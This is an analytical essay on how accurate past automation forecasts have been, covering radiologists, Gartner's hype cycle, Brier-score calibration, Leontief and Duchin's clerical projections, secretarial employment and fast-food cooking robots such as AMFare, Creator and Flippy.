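# Automation hype and the calibration of AI risk forecasts

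## Automation predictions, hype cycles and calibration

People have been predicting that machines would take over more human work since the first electronic computers. In his 1949 book *Giant Brains*, Edmund Berkeley marvelled that the ENIAC computer could do 500 multiplications of ten-digit numbers a second, and foresaw automatic stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Later forecasters expected machines to replace secretaries, fast-food cooks and drivers, often by a stated year, but most of those years passed without it happening. In *AI: great expectations*, the roboticist Brooks (1988) put Berkeley's predictions first in a series of expectations that had exceeded results. Next came factory robots, then expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules), then neural networks, which in 1988 were in fashion for the second time.

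When Brooks reread the column in 2025, two of Berkeley's three machines existed, as software that takes dictation and software that translates. Brooks now thought Berkeley had been right about the direction but had no real way of knowing when or whether such machines would come. By Brooks's figures, the computers that do this work multiply numbers about a hundred billion times faster than the ones Berkeley admired.

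Confident predictions of automation have failed repeatedly. One response is to treat every new AI forecast as another false alarm. Another is to judge each forecast on its own evidence, since the predicted automatic stenographer did arrive. Choosing between these responses requires establishing what the old predictions claimed and measuring how wrong they were.

### Capability, deployment and displacement

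The prediction "machines will replace radiologists" can be a claim about capability, deployment or displacement. Capability is what a machine can do in a test or demonstration, deployment is how widely it is in paid, everyday use, and displacement is how many human jobs or working hours it has removed. A machine that passes every test may never be deployed because it costs too much or because nobody will accept liability for its mistakes. Even a machine in use everywhere may remove no jobs if it does only part of the work or if demand for the work grows.

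Radiology, the medical specialty that reads X-rays and other scans, is the usual example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounted in Fortune, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do radiologists' tasks better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates this prediction about capability from the advice to stop training people, which made sense only if AI went on to displace radiologists.

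Hinton has a reasonable case on capability. Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) credits AI with more accurate diagnosis and better triage (sorting urgent scans from routine ones). In September 2026, Science published a paper on a Chinese imaging model. The technology outlet 新智元, in *Hinton错了！* (2026) ("Hinton was wrong!"), called the model the first general-purpose system at expert level. But the evidence is mixed. The RadLE 2.0 benchmark tested 16 AI models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases, and The Decoder reported that many of the models gave wrong findings with full confidence. Hinton's prediction seems right in direction for reading images, with the timing nearer ten years than five.

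The forecast was wrong about displacement. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. These technologists operate the scanners, so the shortage is better evidence of demand for scans than of how well software reads them.

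Demand is probably a large part of the explanation. The radiologists who spoke to CNN pointed to an ageing population and to doctors ordering more scans. The software can also add work. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Imaging Technology News that detection tools can slow a department down because somebody has to work out which detections are false. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since conceded that his forecast was too early and too narrowly focused on image analysis, and he now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". That efficiency does reduce the working hours each scan takes, but so far the growing number of scans seems to have absorbed the hours saved.

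Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online catalogue of failed forecasts, lists Hinton's claim that deep learning would "do better than radiologists", gives it a due date of 2021 and marks it incorrect because the number of practising radiologists in the United States grew. The verdict may well be right for 2021, but a head count cannot establish it, since hospitals can hire more radiologists while the software overtakes them at reading scans. The forecast was wrong mostly about hospitals, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this entry that AI researchers exaggerate what AI can do.

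### The Gartner curve and the wider booms

A hype cycle is a rise in public expectations about a technology followed by disappointment, sometimes repeated. The phrase comes from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology. In 1995 its analyst Jackie Fenn drew a curve of the cycle. According to the blogger David Gerard, she adapted it from a graph in a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Publicity about a new technology raises expectations to a peak, and they then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" before recovering slowly until the technology reaches a plateau of ordinary, productive use. Every year Gartner publishes a chart that places dozens of technologies along the curve.

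Gartner describes the vertical axis of its hype cycle chart as measuring expectations, so a technology's position on the chart doesn't measure its capability. In June 2024 Gartner placed generative AI past the "peak of inflated expectations", and 404 Media reported this alongside warnings from banks and research firms that AI companies had over-promised. Because Gartner was judging expectations and business value, it could have given generative AI the same position whether the models were improving fast or had stopped improving.

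Gartner's curve follows a single technology, whereas the economist Robin Hanson describes booms of concern about automation in general, which return every few decades with different machines at the centre. People confuse the two when they say that AI is "in a hype cycle". Those who mean the Gartner curve usually predict a recovery after the disappointment, while those who mean the recurring booms usually predict that this one will fade as the others did. AI's history fits the Gartner curve poorly. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) notes the excitement of the 1960s over an early chatbot called ELIZA, the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s when interest and money drained away, and a decline in research interest as late as 2020, just before generative AI took off.

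The curve has fit even single technologies poorly when researchers have checked it against Gartner's own charts. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy and utility technologies through the charts of 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power generation from gasified coal), they also counted news articles and search requests. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for evidence of hype cycles and again found inconsistencies.

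The investor Michael Mullany reviewed all seventeen emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* reprints Mullany's conclusion that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. Mullany attributes the impression that it does to memory, because people remember their predictions as better than they were and remember the technologies that survived, which are still around them. *Worth Reading* (2020), a note on a networking engineer's blog, adds Mullany's findings that many technologies simply died and that some major ones went unnoticed even as they became mainstream. Gerard gives the example of the smartphone, which appeared on the recovering part of the curve in 2006 without ever having been at the peak.

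The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover. If both figures use the same definition of recovery, only about half of all technologies fall into the trough, since the four in ten that recover from it make up a fifth of the total. Cloud computing and social media, for example, spread without a bust.

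These estimates are uncertain because Gartner positions technologies by judgment, drawing on stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. A technology that disappears from the chart may have failed, or Gartner may only have lost interest in it. The Economist itself quotes a researcher who calls the data "vibe-based". The timing is even less certain. Gartner's website gives three to five years as a common length for the passage, while Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times that it can last from 10 to 30 years, a range so wide that the curve rules out very little.

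Hype is nonetheless real. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) covered internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that patterns of hype vary a lot. *Modeling Hype* simulates how expectations, media attention and technical progress reinforce one another, and preliminary runs produce an overshoot. This mechanism is plausible, but a simulation can't show how often it operates. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that few studies have systematically validated the hype curve with real-time data. The presence of hype is weak evidence about AI's prospects in either direction, because neither a crash after excitement nor a comeback after disappointment is guaranteed.

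### Calibration and the Brier score

Saying that a prediction failed is a crude way to judge a forecast. If someone gives an event a 30% chance, neither outcome alone shows that they made a mistake. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Meteorologists had to work out early how to score forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) remarked that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, and that a major difficulty was agreeing on "a scale of goodness". For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better,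 with 0 for a perfect record and 1 for a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time.

Suppose two people forecast whether a hospital chain will let software sign off routine chest X-rays by the end of next year. One gives it a 10% chance, the other gives it 40%, and it happens. The 10% forecaster scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the 40% forecaster scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. If it had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16, and the 10% forecaster would have had the better score instead.

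The 0.81 does not show that the 10% forecaster was miscalibrated. Events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten, and this may have been the one. What separates the two forecasters is how they do over many events of the same kind:

| How often such events happen | Average score when always giving 10% | Average score when always giving 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.09 | 0.18 |
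| 25% of the time | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 40% of the time | 0.33 | 0.24 |

If the events happen 10% of the time, the 10% forecaster has a lower average score than the 40% forecaster, and the reverse is true if they happen 40% of the time. The average is lowest when the stated probability matches the actual frequency, so forecasters have a reason to state what they believe. The score also rewards the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but scores 0.25 every time, and a forecaster with that ability will get a lower average.

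With enough outcomes, miscalibration becomes easy to detect. If a forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of twenty unrelated events, about two should happen. If eight happen, luck is a poor explanation, since a calibrated forecaster would see eight or more only about once in 2,400 such sets.

Failed forecasts count as separate evidence only to the extent that they are unrelated. If twenty companies promise driverless cars for the same year and all of them miss, they probably shared one mistaken belief about how hard driving is, so the twenty misses provide little more evidence than one. A set of forecasts used to judge accuracy also has to include those that came true, because a list of only failures has a failure rate of 100% however good the forecasters were.

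Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A single change of belief can be an overreaction, which is a larger change than the evidence warrants, or an underreaction, which is a smaller one. Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to the claim that machines will do most of a certain job within ten years, then sees a demonstration that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds should go from 3:7 to 6:7, or a probability of about 46%. Jumping to 80% would be an overreaction, and moving only to 33% would be an underreaction.

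People can overreact or underreact to bad news too. A person who decides after two missed deadlines that a machine will never be built has probably overreacted, and an investor who believes the same company's tenth promise as readily as its first has underreacted. Identifying which error someone has made requires an estimate of how strong the evidence was, and people arguing about automation usually disagree about that.

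### What makes a prediction scoreable

Scoring a prediction requires a date by which the event must happen, a measure of the event, and a rule for deciding whether the measure has been met. Judging calibration also requires a probability. The World Meteorological Organization's guide to forecast verification lists separate methods for forecasts with probabilities and forecasts in words, such as a five-day outlook. Weather services can compare a worded forecast with the weather by eye, or sort both into categories, but they can't use the methods for probabilities. Most public predictions about automation are also given in words rather than probabilities.

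Hinton's prediction about radiologists is more specific than most, but it is still too vague to score reliably. Its deadline is either 2021 or 2026, depending on whether one counts the "ten at most". Hinton also did not define "better". He did not specify which scans to use, how to establish the correct diagnosis, or how to judge a system that beats radiologists on chest X-rays but loses to them on brain scans. "Completely obvious" is not a probability either. If the prediction failed, it would get a Brier score of 0.98 if the phrase were read as 99%, but 0.64 if it were read as 80%.

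A scoreable version of the capability claim could be that, by the end of 2026, some system will make fewer errors than a panel of ten radiologists on 1,000 unseen scans of mixed kinds. Biopsy or later illness would settle each diagnosis, and the forecast would count as wrong if nobody had run the test by the deadline. The displacement claim needs a different measure, such as whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts fewer radiologists in 2026 than in 2016. A forecaster could reasonably give the two claims very different probabilities.

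Vague predictions also change as people repeat them. In a 1988 column, Brooks wrote that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would converse in English with neural networks. In 2025 Brooks went back to the paper, by Bernard Widrow. It described a machine with six artificial neurons and a plan to build a larger one within a year, and it ended with the hope that people would teach such machines "with the language of men, not with machine language". Brooks had inferred that this meant English, and seems to have inferred the 1963 deadline for the end of programming too. Brooks admitted overstating the claim. Anyone who scores old automation forecasts has to find the original wording first, because the version in circulation may be bolder than what the forecaster wrote.

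## Predictions that office machines would replace secretaries

American companies began using computers for office records in the mid-1950s, and some experts predicted that the machines would displace large numbers of clerical workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) noted in *Technological change and employment* (1987) that employers had generally laid off few people because of new technology. The number of clerical workers grew from about 10 million in 1960 (15% of total employment) to more than 18 million in 1980 (19%), according to Riche (1982), a BLS economist.

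*Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) uses "clerical" broadly, though, to include bank tellers, postal clerks and teachers' aides as well as secretaries and typists. Growth of 8 million jobs is good evidence that clerical work did not collapse, but weaker evidence about secretaries, the focus of the next round of predictions.

### The office of the future

BusinessWeek (1975) described the office as the last part of the corporation that had not been automated. It wrote that "in almost a matter of months" office automation had become a complete system that would revolutionise how offices work, and called this "the gospel being preached by office equipment makers and the research community".

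According to Business Insider's *40 Years Ago*, George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, predicted that in 1995 there would be a terminal with a television-style display and a keyboard. He also questioned how much printed paper anyone would want by then. The futurist Alvin Toffler had gone further in 1970, calling making paper copies "a primitive use of machines". American Heritage's *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2025) reports that the amount of paper instead kept increasing despite a series of technologies meant to replace it.

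Pake was right about the equipment and roughly right about the timing, since desktop computers were common in offices by 1995. The people BusinessWeek interviewed also wondered whether anyone could make terminals "friendly" enough for executives to use. Ease of use turned out to matter a great deal for secretaries. In the late 1970s, a "word processor" usually meant a specialised machine that typists operated, such as the ones Wang Laboratories sold. Once word processing became a program on a personal computer, managers who used to dictate letters could type them themselves.

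In 1984 David Roessner and colleagues at Georgia Tech polled eight experts in banking and eight in insurance, in two rounds, about office technology up to 2000. According to Hunt and Hunt, Roessner's team concluded that optical scanning and voice recognition would be in widespread use by 1992 and would eliminate human keying of text and data. The US still had 131,800 data entry keyers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, which projects that the number will fall by about a quarter by 2035.

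### Leontief and Duchin's clerical forecast

The most elaborate forecast of the period came from the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University, in *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000* (1984). In the 1986 book version of the study, they concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the economy adjusted, but their outlook for clerical workers was much worse.

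Leontief and Duchin used input-output analysis, which starts from tables of what each industry buys from every other industry to make its own product. They combined these tables with a forecast of demand from consumers, government and other final buyers to calculate how much each industry would have to produce. They then multiplied each industry's output by the number of workers it needed per unit of output in each occupation, and added the results to get total employment. For example, an industry that produces $500 million of output and needs two secretaries per million dollars employs 1,000 secretaries. If word processors cut the requirement to 1.5, it employs 750. Leontief and Duchin took most of their demand forecast from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so their own contribution was to estimate how computers would change these requirements.

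They ran four scenarios. The first assumed no further automation after 1980, and the second assumed slower adoption of computers than the third. All three projected more jobs than people to fill them. The fourth kept the third scenario's pattern of demand but scaled it down to fit the expected labour force. Hunt and Hunt use the fourth scenario to compare the study with other forecasts.

Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processing would cut the labour needed for typing by 80% and that 70% of typists would have it by 1990. They made the same assumptions for secretaries' typing, but supposed that only 24% of secretaries typed full time and that the rest spent a fifth of their time on it. Typing would then take up about 39% of all secretarial time (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.20). Saving 80% of that time for 70% of secretaries would reduce the secretarial labour needed for a given amount of work by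 about 22%. Leontief and Duchin expected networked office systems to reduce it further.

In the fourth scenario, clerical employment falls slightly, from 18.0 million in 1982 to 17.8 million in 1995, while total employment grows by a third to 143.8 million, so the clerical share falls from 16.8% to 12.4%. The number of secretaries falls by 7%, from 4.95 million to 4.59 million, and the number of office machine operators by 72%. The number of cashiers, who also count as clerical workers, grows by 39%.

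The actual clerical share in 2000 was 17.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000*, which is based on Wyatt and Hecker's *Occupational changes during the 20th century* (2006). That is five percentage points above the projection, and the gap would be wider if the projected decline had continued from 1995 to 2000. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since Riche's share for 1980 was already about two points above Leontief and Duchin's for 1982, but the remaining error is still large.

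Hunt and Hunt had identified the likely causes by 1986. The 80% saving came from the most optimistic source available, a trade magazine article that credited word processing with raising output by 500 to 1,000%. Leontief and Duchin also cited studies that supported savings of up to 50%, one of them at a Wall Street law firm, and a research organisation that had reduced its labour requirements by 20%. The model's conclusion depended heavily on which of these anecdotes they relied on. With a 50% saving on typing, the 22% reduction in secretarial labour shrinks to about 14%, and with a 20% saving it shrinks to between 5 and 6%.

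They also assumed that word processing would create no lasting new work. Hunt and Hunt called this "untenable" because people who can revise documents easily ask for more drafts, more form letters and more updated reports. A firm with only one secretary also does not dismiss that person just because typing takes less time.

An assumption that had little to do with offices also lowered the projected clerical share. Leontief and Duchin allowed no productivity growth except from computers, so occupations that computers barely affected had to hire in proportion to demand. Farm employment in the model grew by almost 46%, which Hunt and Hunt remark nobody really predicted. Because the scenario fixed the size of the labour force, the extra farm workers reduced the clerical share. The 12.4% figure is therefore partly an artefact of this assumption, which makes it weaker evidence that experts overrated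 word processors.

More conventional methods predicted the clerical total better. BLS expected clerical jobs to grow slightly more slowly than all jobs between 1982 and 1995. Matthew Drennan extended past trends in six office industries and also projected slower growth, from 3.1 million clerical jobs in 1978 to 4.2 million in 1990. The clerical share of jobs fell from about 19% in 1980 to 17.4% in 2000, which looks much closer to these forecasts than to Leontief and Duchin's.

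### Counting secretaries

The clerical share seems to have peaked between 1980 and 2000. The peak for secretaries alone is harder to date because the official categories and surveys have changed. When Hunt and Hunt wrote, BLS had recently switched its occupational projections from a household survey, in which people describe their own jobs, to an employer survey. Leontief and Duchin's figures don't list typists separately, whereas BLS now counts "word processors and typists" apart from secretaries. BLS also divides secretaries and administrative assistants into executive, legal, medical and all others.

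*A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce*, a July 2026 Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, cites household survey figures of about 3.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2004 and 2.1 million in 2024. But *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), lists 3,453,100 jobs in 2024. The two official counts for 2024 differ by about as much as the survey count fell in twenty years. The 2.1 million is close to the 1,944,000 jobs that BLS puts in its "all others" category, so some of the apparent fall may be reclassification. A long decline is still the best reading. Emily Rolen, the lead economist for employment projections at BLS, told the Associated Press that productivity-enhancing technology has been limiting demand for office workers for several rounds of projections.

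In its latest projection, for 2025 to 2035, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs in the "all others" category to fall 6%, from 1,889,800 to 1,775,700, and jobs for word processors and typists to fall from 40,400 to 26,500. A year earlier, it projected a fall of only 2% in the same secretarial category for 2024 to 2034, and almost no change in the four categories combined. The careers website MyFuture still lists a projected 10% fall for 2022 to 2032. Official projections for the job have gone from −10% to −2% to −6% within a few years, so the latest one deserves a wide margin of error.

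### From typing to coordination

Secretaries kept their job title after much of their original work disappeared. Lumen Learning's *Computer Technology Increases the Demand for Some Workers* compares two editions of the Labor Department's occupational handbook. In 1976 its editors wrote that most secretaries "type, take shorthand, and deal with callers". By 2000 they were writing that the secretary's role had "greatly evolved" as technology spread through offices. Today's entry includes scheduling, arranging meetings, maintaining databases, negotiating with vendors and managing stockrooms.

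Machines and managers each took over some of the work secretaries used to do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says that technology lets staff prepare their own documents, that many managers now do tasks their secretaries used to do, and that many executive secretaries support more than one manager. Typists had fewer other duties, which is probably why so few are left. Some of their work also moved to other people. TechInformed, summarising BLS's analysis, lists substitution by other workers alongside machine learning as a threat to word-processing jobs.

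Growing demand can preserve office jobs, as it has radiologists' jobs. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel adds that employers often redefine a job around the tasks that remain. He examined occupations that writers on automation had called vulnerable and found little evidence that job losses were accelerating overall. His article came out before most offices used generative AI, so it is better evidence about earlier software.

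Growth in one industry can also hide losses in others. Medical secretaries held 850,000 jobs in 2024, and BLS expects that number to grow 4% by 2034 because health care is expanding, but it expects the number of legal secretary jobs to fall 6%. Employers can shrink their secretarial staff quite fast with few dismissals by not filling vacancies. BLS projects about 358,300 openings a year for secretaries of all kinds, equal to roughly a tenth of the occupation, and most of these are to replace people who leave.

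### What AI has changed so far

AI now does much of the secretarial work that remained. Executive assistant Deanna Danger told the Associated Press, in the story the Daily Herald carried, that Copilot and ChatGPT take notes in meetings and that work that used to take hours now takes under five minutes. Another assistant, Stephanie Martinez, used AI to sift through a software company's customer communications, pick out customers who might write good reviews and draft emails to them. *Administrative hiring trends and highest-paid jobs* puts the share of administrative staff using AI at 26% in 2024 and 53% in 2025, though it comes from a staffing firm that places such workers and has an interest in telling them to learn AI.

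Martinez's employer, Oana Manolache, once wrote "I will fire anyone who doesn't use AI" but says AI could not replace Martinez, whose job is now largely judgment calls and relationships. This is weak evidence that the occupation is safe, because reporters are most likely to find assistants who still have jobs and bosses who chose to keep them. Martinez also works from El Salvador for an American company, so some jobs that disappear from US figures may have moved abroad.

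Secretarial employment has continued to decline without an obvious break. The Daily Herald reported from BLS data that the number of secretaries outside the medical, legal and executive categories fell by 31,030, or 1.8%, in the year to May 2025. That is slower than the average decline of about 2.5% a year in the household survey, where the number of secretaries fell from 3.5 million to 2.1 million. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations BLS considers exposed to AI shrank by 0.2% over the same twelve months, while total employment grew by 0.8%. The unemployment rate among office and administrative workers rose from 3.6% in June 2025 to 4% in June 2026, still below the rate for all workers.

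These counts are from May 2025, too early to reflect what more recent AI agents have done. The 6% projection isn't conclusive either, because BLS assumes in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology will progress at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, the Oxford researchers who rated secretaries as highly automatable, have argued that BLS projections lag behind technology. For now, the projection is best read as an estimate of what will happen to secretaries if AI affects their jobs about as much as the word processor did.

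### Wrong, early or right for another reason

A forecast with a date is wrong if the date passes without the event. Leontief and Duchin's forecast of the clerical share for 1995 was wrong, even though secretarial work shrank later. The experts of the 1950s are harder to judge because their prediction, at least as BLS economists retold it, had no date. Without one, nobody can calculate a delay ratio (the actual wait divided by the predicted wait), and predicting that something will happen "eventually" is too easy to deserve much credit.

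Computers may well have removed clerical work from the start, with the growth in paperwork hiding the effect. Without computers, there might have been 25 million clerical workers in 1980 instead of 18 million. That would count as displacement in working hours, but the prediction was that job opportunities would shrink, and for decades they grew. Someone who was 20 in 1975 and avoided secretarial work because of the office of the future would have been 49 in 2004, when the household survey still counted 3.5 million secretaries.

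A prediction that comes true late counts as "early" only if the predicted cause brought it about. The prediction about typists was early in this sense, because the specialised job nearly disappeared largely because word processing made typing cheap. The case of secretaries is more mixed. Leontief and Duchin expected firms to need fewer secretaries because word processors would save typing time, but part of the decline came from managers doing the work themselves. The prediction was therefore partly right for a different reason, and the fall in the number of secretaries is weaker evidence of the forecasters' understanding than it appears.

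| Kind of claim | Claim | Who made it | Due date | State now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scanning and voice recognition good enough to replace keying | Roessner's team | 1992 | True for much office text, long after the date |
| Deployment | A terminal with a screen and keyboard in the office | Pake | 1995 | Happened roughly on time |
| Displacement | Clerical jobs down to 12.4% of employment | Leontief and Duchin | 1995 | Wrong: 17.4% in 2000 |
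| Displacement | Computers displace large numbers of clerical workers | Experts in the mid-1950s | None | Jobs grew until at least 1980; typists nearly gone, secretaries in decline |

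## Predictions that robots would make the burgers

Inventors have been building machines that cook fast food since the 1930s. Some of the machines made good meals, but very few restaurants installed them. Word processors, by contrast, reached almost every office, and forecasters were wrong about what would happen to secretaries afterwards.

### The automated drive-in

In 1931 a Childs restaurant in New York let diners press a button at their table to start a machine that made stacks of three pancakes. Childs removed the machines in 1938. A year later a restaurant called Roboshef opened in San Francisco, where one employee with an automated cooker could produce 120 meals an hour. Jan Whitaker lists both in Restaurant-ing Through History's *Automation, part II*. The article also includes AMFare, a far more ambitious system that the American Machine & Foundry Company (AMF), a maker of bowling-alley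 equipment, offered to drive-ins in 1964.

AMFare consisted of six connected machines that made 16 menu items. According to Quartz's *America has been trying to automate cheeseburgers for more than 50 years*, the system stamped out beef patties, carried them through a hot grill and put them on buns it had sliced and toasted. It also fried the chips and mixed the drinks. AMF executives said it could serve a complete meal in four minutes. A Popular Mechanics writer who tried one of the burgers in 1966 called it "the best meal I've ever had at a drive-in".

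Five restaurants used AMFare by 1968, after which Whitaker loses track of it. The financial case for the system was never strong. An AMF executive estimated that a drive-in with the system needed 40 hours of labour a day, compared with 90 for an ordinary one with the same sales. At the minimum wage of $1.25 an hour, the 50 hours saved were worth about $1,900 a month, $400 more than the $1,500 lease. Whitaker adds that the machines broke down regularly and needed a well-paid, full-time technician. Even at twice the minimum wage, a technician would have cost about $430 a month, more than the $400 left after the lease.

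People also still had to take orders, deliver the food and clean the machines. The caption of a Harvard Art Museums photograph, *World's First Fully Automated Restaurant (Sixth of eight)*, describes an attendant matching each item to a printed order. Electronic ordering and billing was the part of AMFare that spread, and restaurants now use it routinely.

### From Momentum Machines to Creator

Momentum Machines, a San Francisco startup, revived the idea in 2012 with a machine that it said could make 400 burgers an hour. The World Economic Forum's *This robot powered restaurant is edging human workers out of a job* describes a device that sliced the toppings, grilled the patty, and assembled and bagged the burger without human help. Co-founder Alexandros Vardakostas said it was meant to "completely obviate" employees rather than make them more efficient, and the founders estimated that it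 would save an average restaurant $135,000 a year in wages. The company told Business Insider in 2012 that automation might create jobs, because the company would need people to develop the technology and to staff more restaurants. It did not say when the machine would replace workers or when any new jobs would appear.

Fortune's *The World's First Robot-Made Burger Is Here* (2018) reported that the company, by then renamed Creator, sold its first burgers to the public on 27 June 2018. At first it opened only for lunch on Wednesdays and Thursdays, though the founders were already talking about airports and bus stations (Reints, 2018). The Letter Two's *Can AI Build You a Better Burger?* (2018) gives the machine's speed as up to 120 burgers an hour, apparently corrected from 240, which is at least 70% slower than the machine announced in 2012. Business Insider reported more people working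 at Creator than at most other robot restaurants.

Creator extended its hours in early 2020 and then closed when the pandemic came, according to The Spoon's *Creator Temporarily Closes Its Robot Restaurant*. The closure is weak evidence against the machine, because the pandemic closed plenty of ordinary restaurants too. Creator had also opened no second site in the two years since its launch, which is stronger evidence. It later reopened in Daly City, near San Francisco, and then went quiet. The Spoon's *Creator Is Making a Comeback* reports that the company raised roughly $60 million and has returned as a supplier of burger robots to other restaurant brands.

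### Flippy's move from the grill to the fryer

Miso Robotics, founded in 2016, had a more modest plan: a robot arm, Flippy, that worked at an ordinary grill alongside the staff. In 2017 Miso announced that more than 50 CaliBurger restaurants would have such robots by the end of 2019.

Flippy started work at a CaliBurger in Pasadena on 5 March 2018. The restaurant took it off the grill after two days because the staff could not dress burgers as fast as the robot cooked them, according to Live Science's *Humans Couldn't Keep Up with This Burger-Flipping Robot, So They Fired It*. Moss (2020), in *Still Waiting for the Robot Apocalypse*, writes that the robot also kept missing the trays. The explanation that the staff were too slow came from CaliBurger, which had the same parent company as Flippy's maker, Miso. Flippy returned a few months later for a 90-minute lunch shift, five days a week.

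Miso then moved Flippy to the fryer, reasoning that even busy restaurants cook modest numbers of burgers, but many serve fries with almost everything. By October 2020, Moss could find Flippys only in a handful of CaliBurgers and at two baseball stadiums. An offering document for investors (Miso Robotics, 2026) lists three agreements with CaliBurger, all of which ended with the robot's removal between September and December 2024. So Miso fell far short of its target of 50 restaurants, even though CaliBurger was in the same corporate family.

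The other large announcement came from the burger chain White Castle, which said in October 2023 that it intended to put a Flippy in nearly a third of its roughly 350 restaurants, or about 115. It repeated the plan a year later. At the end of 2025, White Castle and a smaller customer, Insert Coin, had 14 of Miso's Flippys in use between them, so White Castle had reached at most 12% of its plan. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet your new robot fry cooks*, notes that Miso had reported 17 units two years earlier. The plan had no deadline, so it has not strictly failed. It was also not an order, since Miso warns investors that its partnerships with brands such as White Castle do not oblige the brands to lease or buy any robots.

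### Kitchen robots in 2026

Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $514,798, up by a third, and a loss of $19.5 million. The company describes its third-generation Flippy as half the size of the previous one and twice as fast. Chief executive Rich Hull told Rogelberg that the first two generations of a disruptive product are "necessary experiments" and that the third is generally the one that scales. Hull may be right, but Miso depends on investors' money, so it has a reason to say this however sales are going. It advertises a target of more than 100,000 American fast-food locations to those investors.

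In June 2026 Miso bought the patents and technology of Zume, a pizza-robot startup that had raised $375 million from the investment firm SoftBank and shut down in 2023. Hull says in QSR Web's *Flippy maker Miso Robotics buys Zume IP to launch pizza automation* (2026) that Zume failed because it was too early. Miso declined to tell QSR Web how many Flippys were in operation.

Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics' Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026) reports that the robots had fried more than 5 million baskets in restaurants by March 2026. Miso estimates that employees can handle about 70 baskets an hour, so 5 million baskets would take them roughly 71,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 36 people. Kitchens rarely fry at top speed, so the true number of hours could be several times higher, but it would still be tiny in a country with more than 600,000 fast-food cooks.

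Machines that fill bowls have spread somewhat further. The salad chain Sweetgreen has one in more than 20 restaurants, according to Restaurant Business, and Sweetgreen executives said two pilot sites had more accurate orders and 10% higher average sales. Wonder, a company that sells food from many restaurant brands out of shared kitchens, bought the business behind the machine for $186.4 million. In September 2026 it announced a new version at one site in Manhattan. The company says the machine can fill up to 500 bowls an hour from 68 ingredients, according to Fast Casual's *Wonder debuts automated bowl-assembly system, plans Northeast and Texas expansion* (2026).

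Wonder's founder, Marc Lore, compares this with 30 bowls an hour for a worker, or perhaps 45. But Gerut (2026) reported in *Marc Lore's robots make 500 burrito bowls an hour* that Lore was guessing at the human figure. The comparison also sets the machine's maximum output against one person's, although staff still add the final touches to each order and presumably refill the ingredients. Bowls per hour of staff time on an ordinary day would be a fairer measure. Wonder has given a dated forecast for installations, originally 50 to 100 in 2027 and now "tens of locations".

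### Fast-food employment since 2012

Employment at limited-service restaurants, the official category that includes fast food, grew 32% between 2012 and 2024, from 4.33 million jobs to 5.71 million. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual series, *Employment for Accommodation and Food Services* (2025), shows one large fall, during the pandemic in 2020. Growth slowed to 0.5% in 2024, but there were far too few robots to have caused the slowdown.

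Cooks are closer to what the burger machines were supposed to replace. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* lists 502,450 fast-food cooks, and the bureau's 2025 count is 620,270. The 23% increase is probably a slight underestimate because the later figure covers only food-service businesses.

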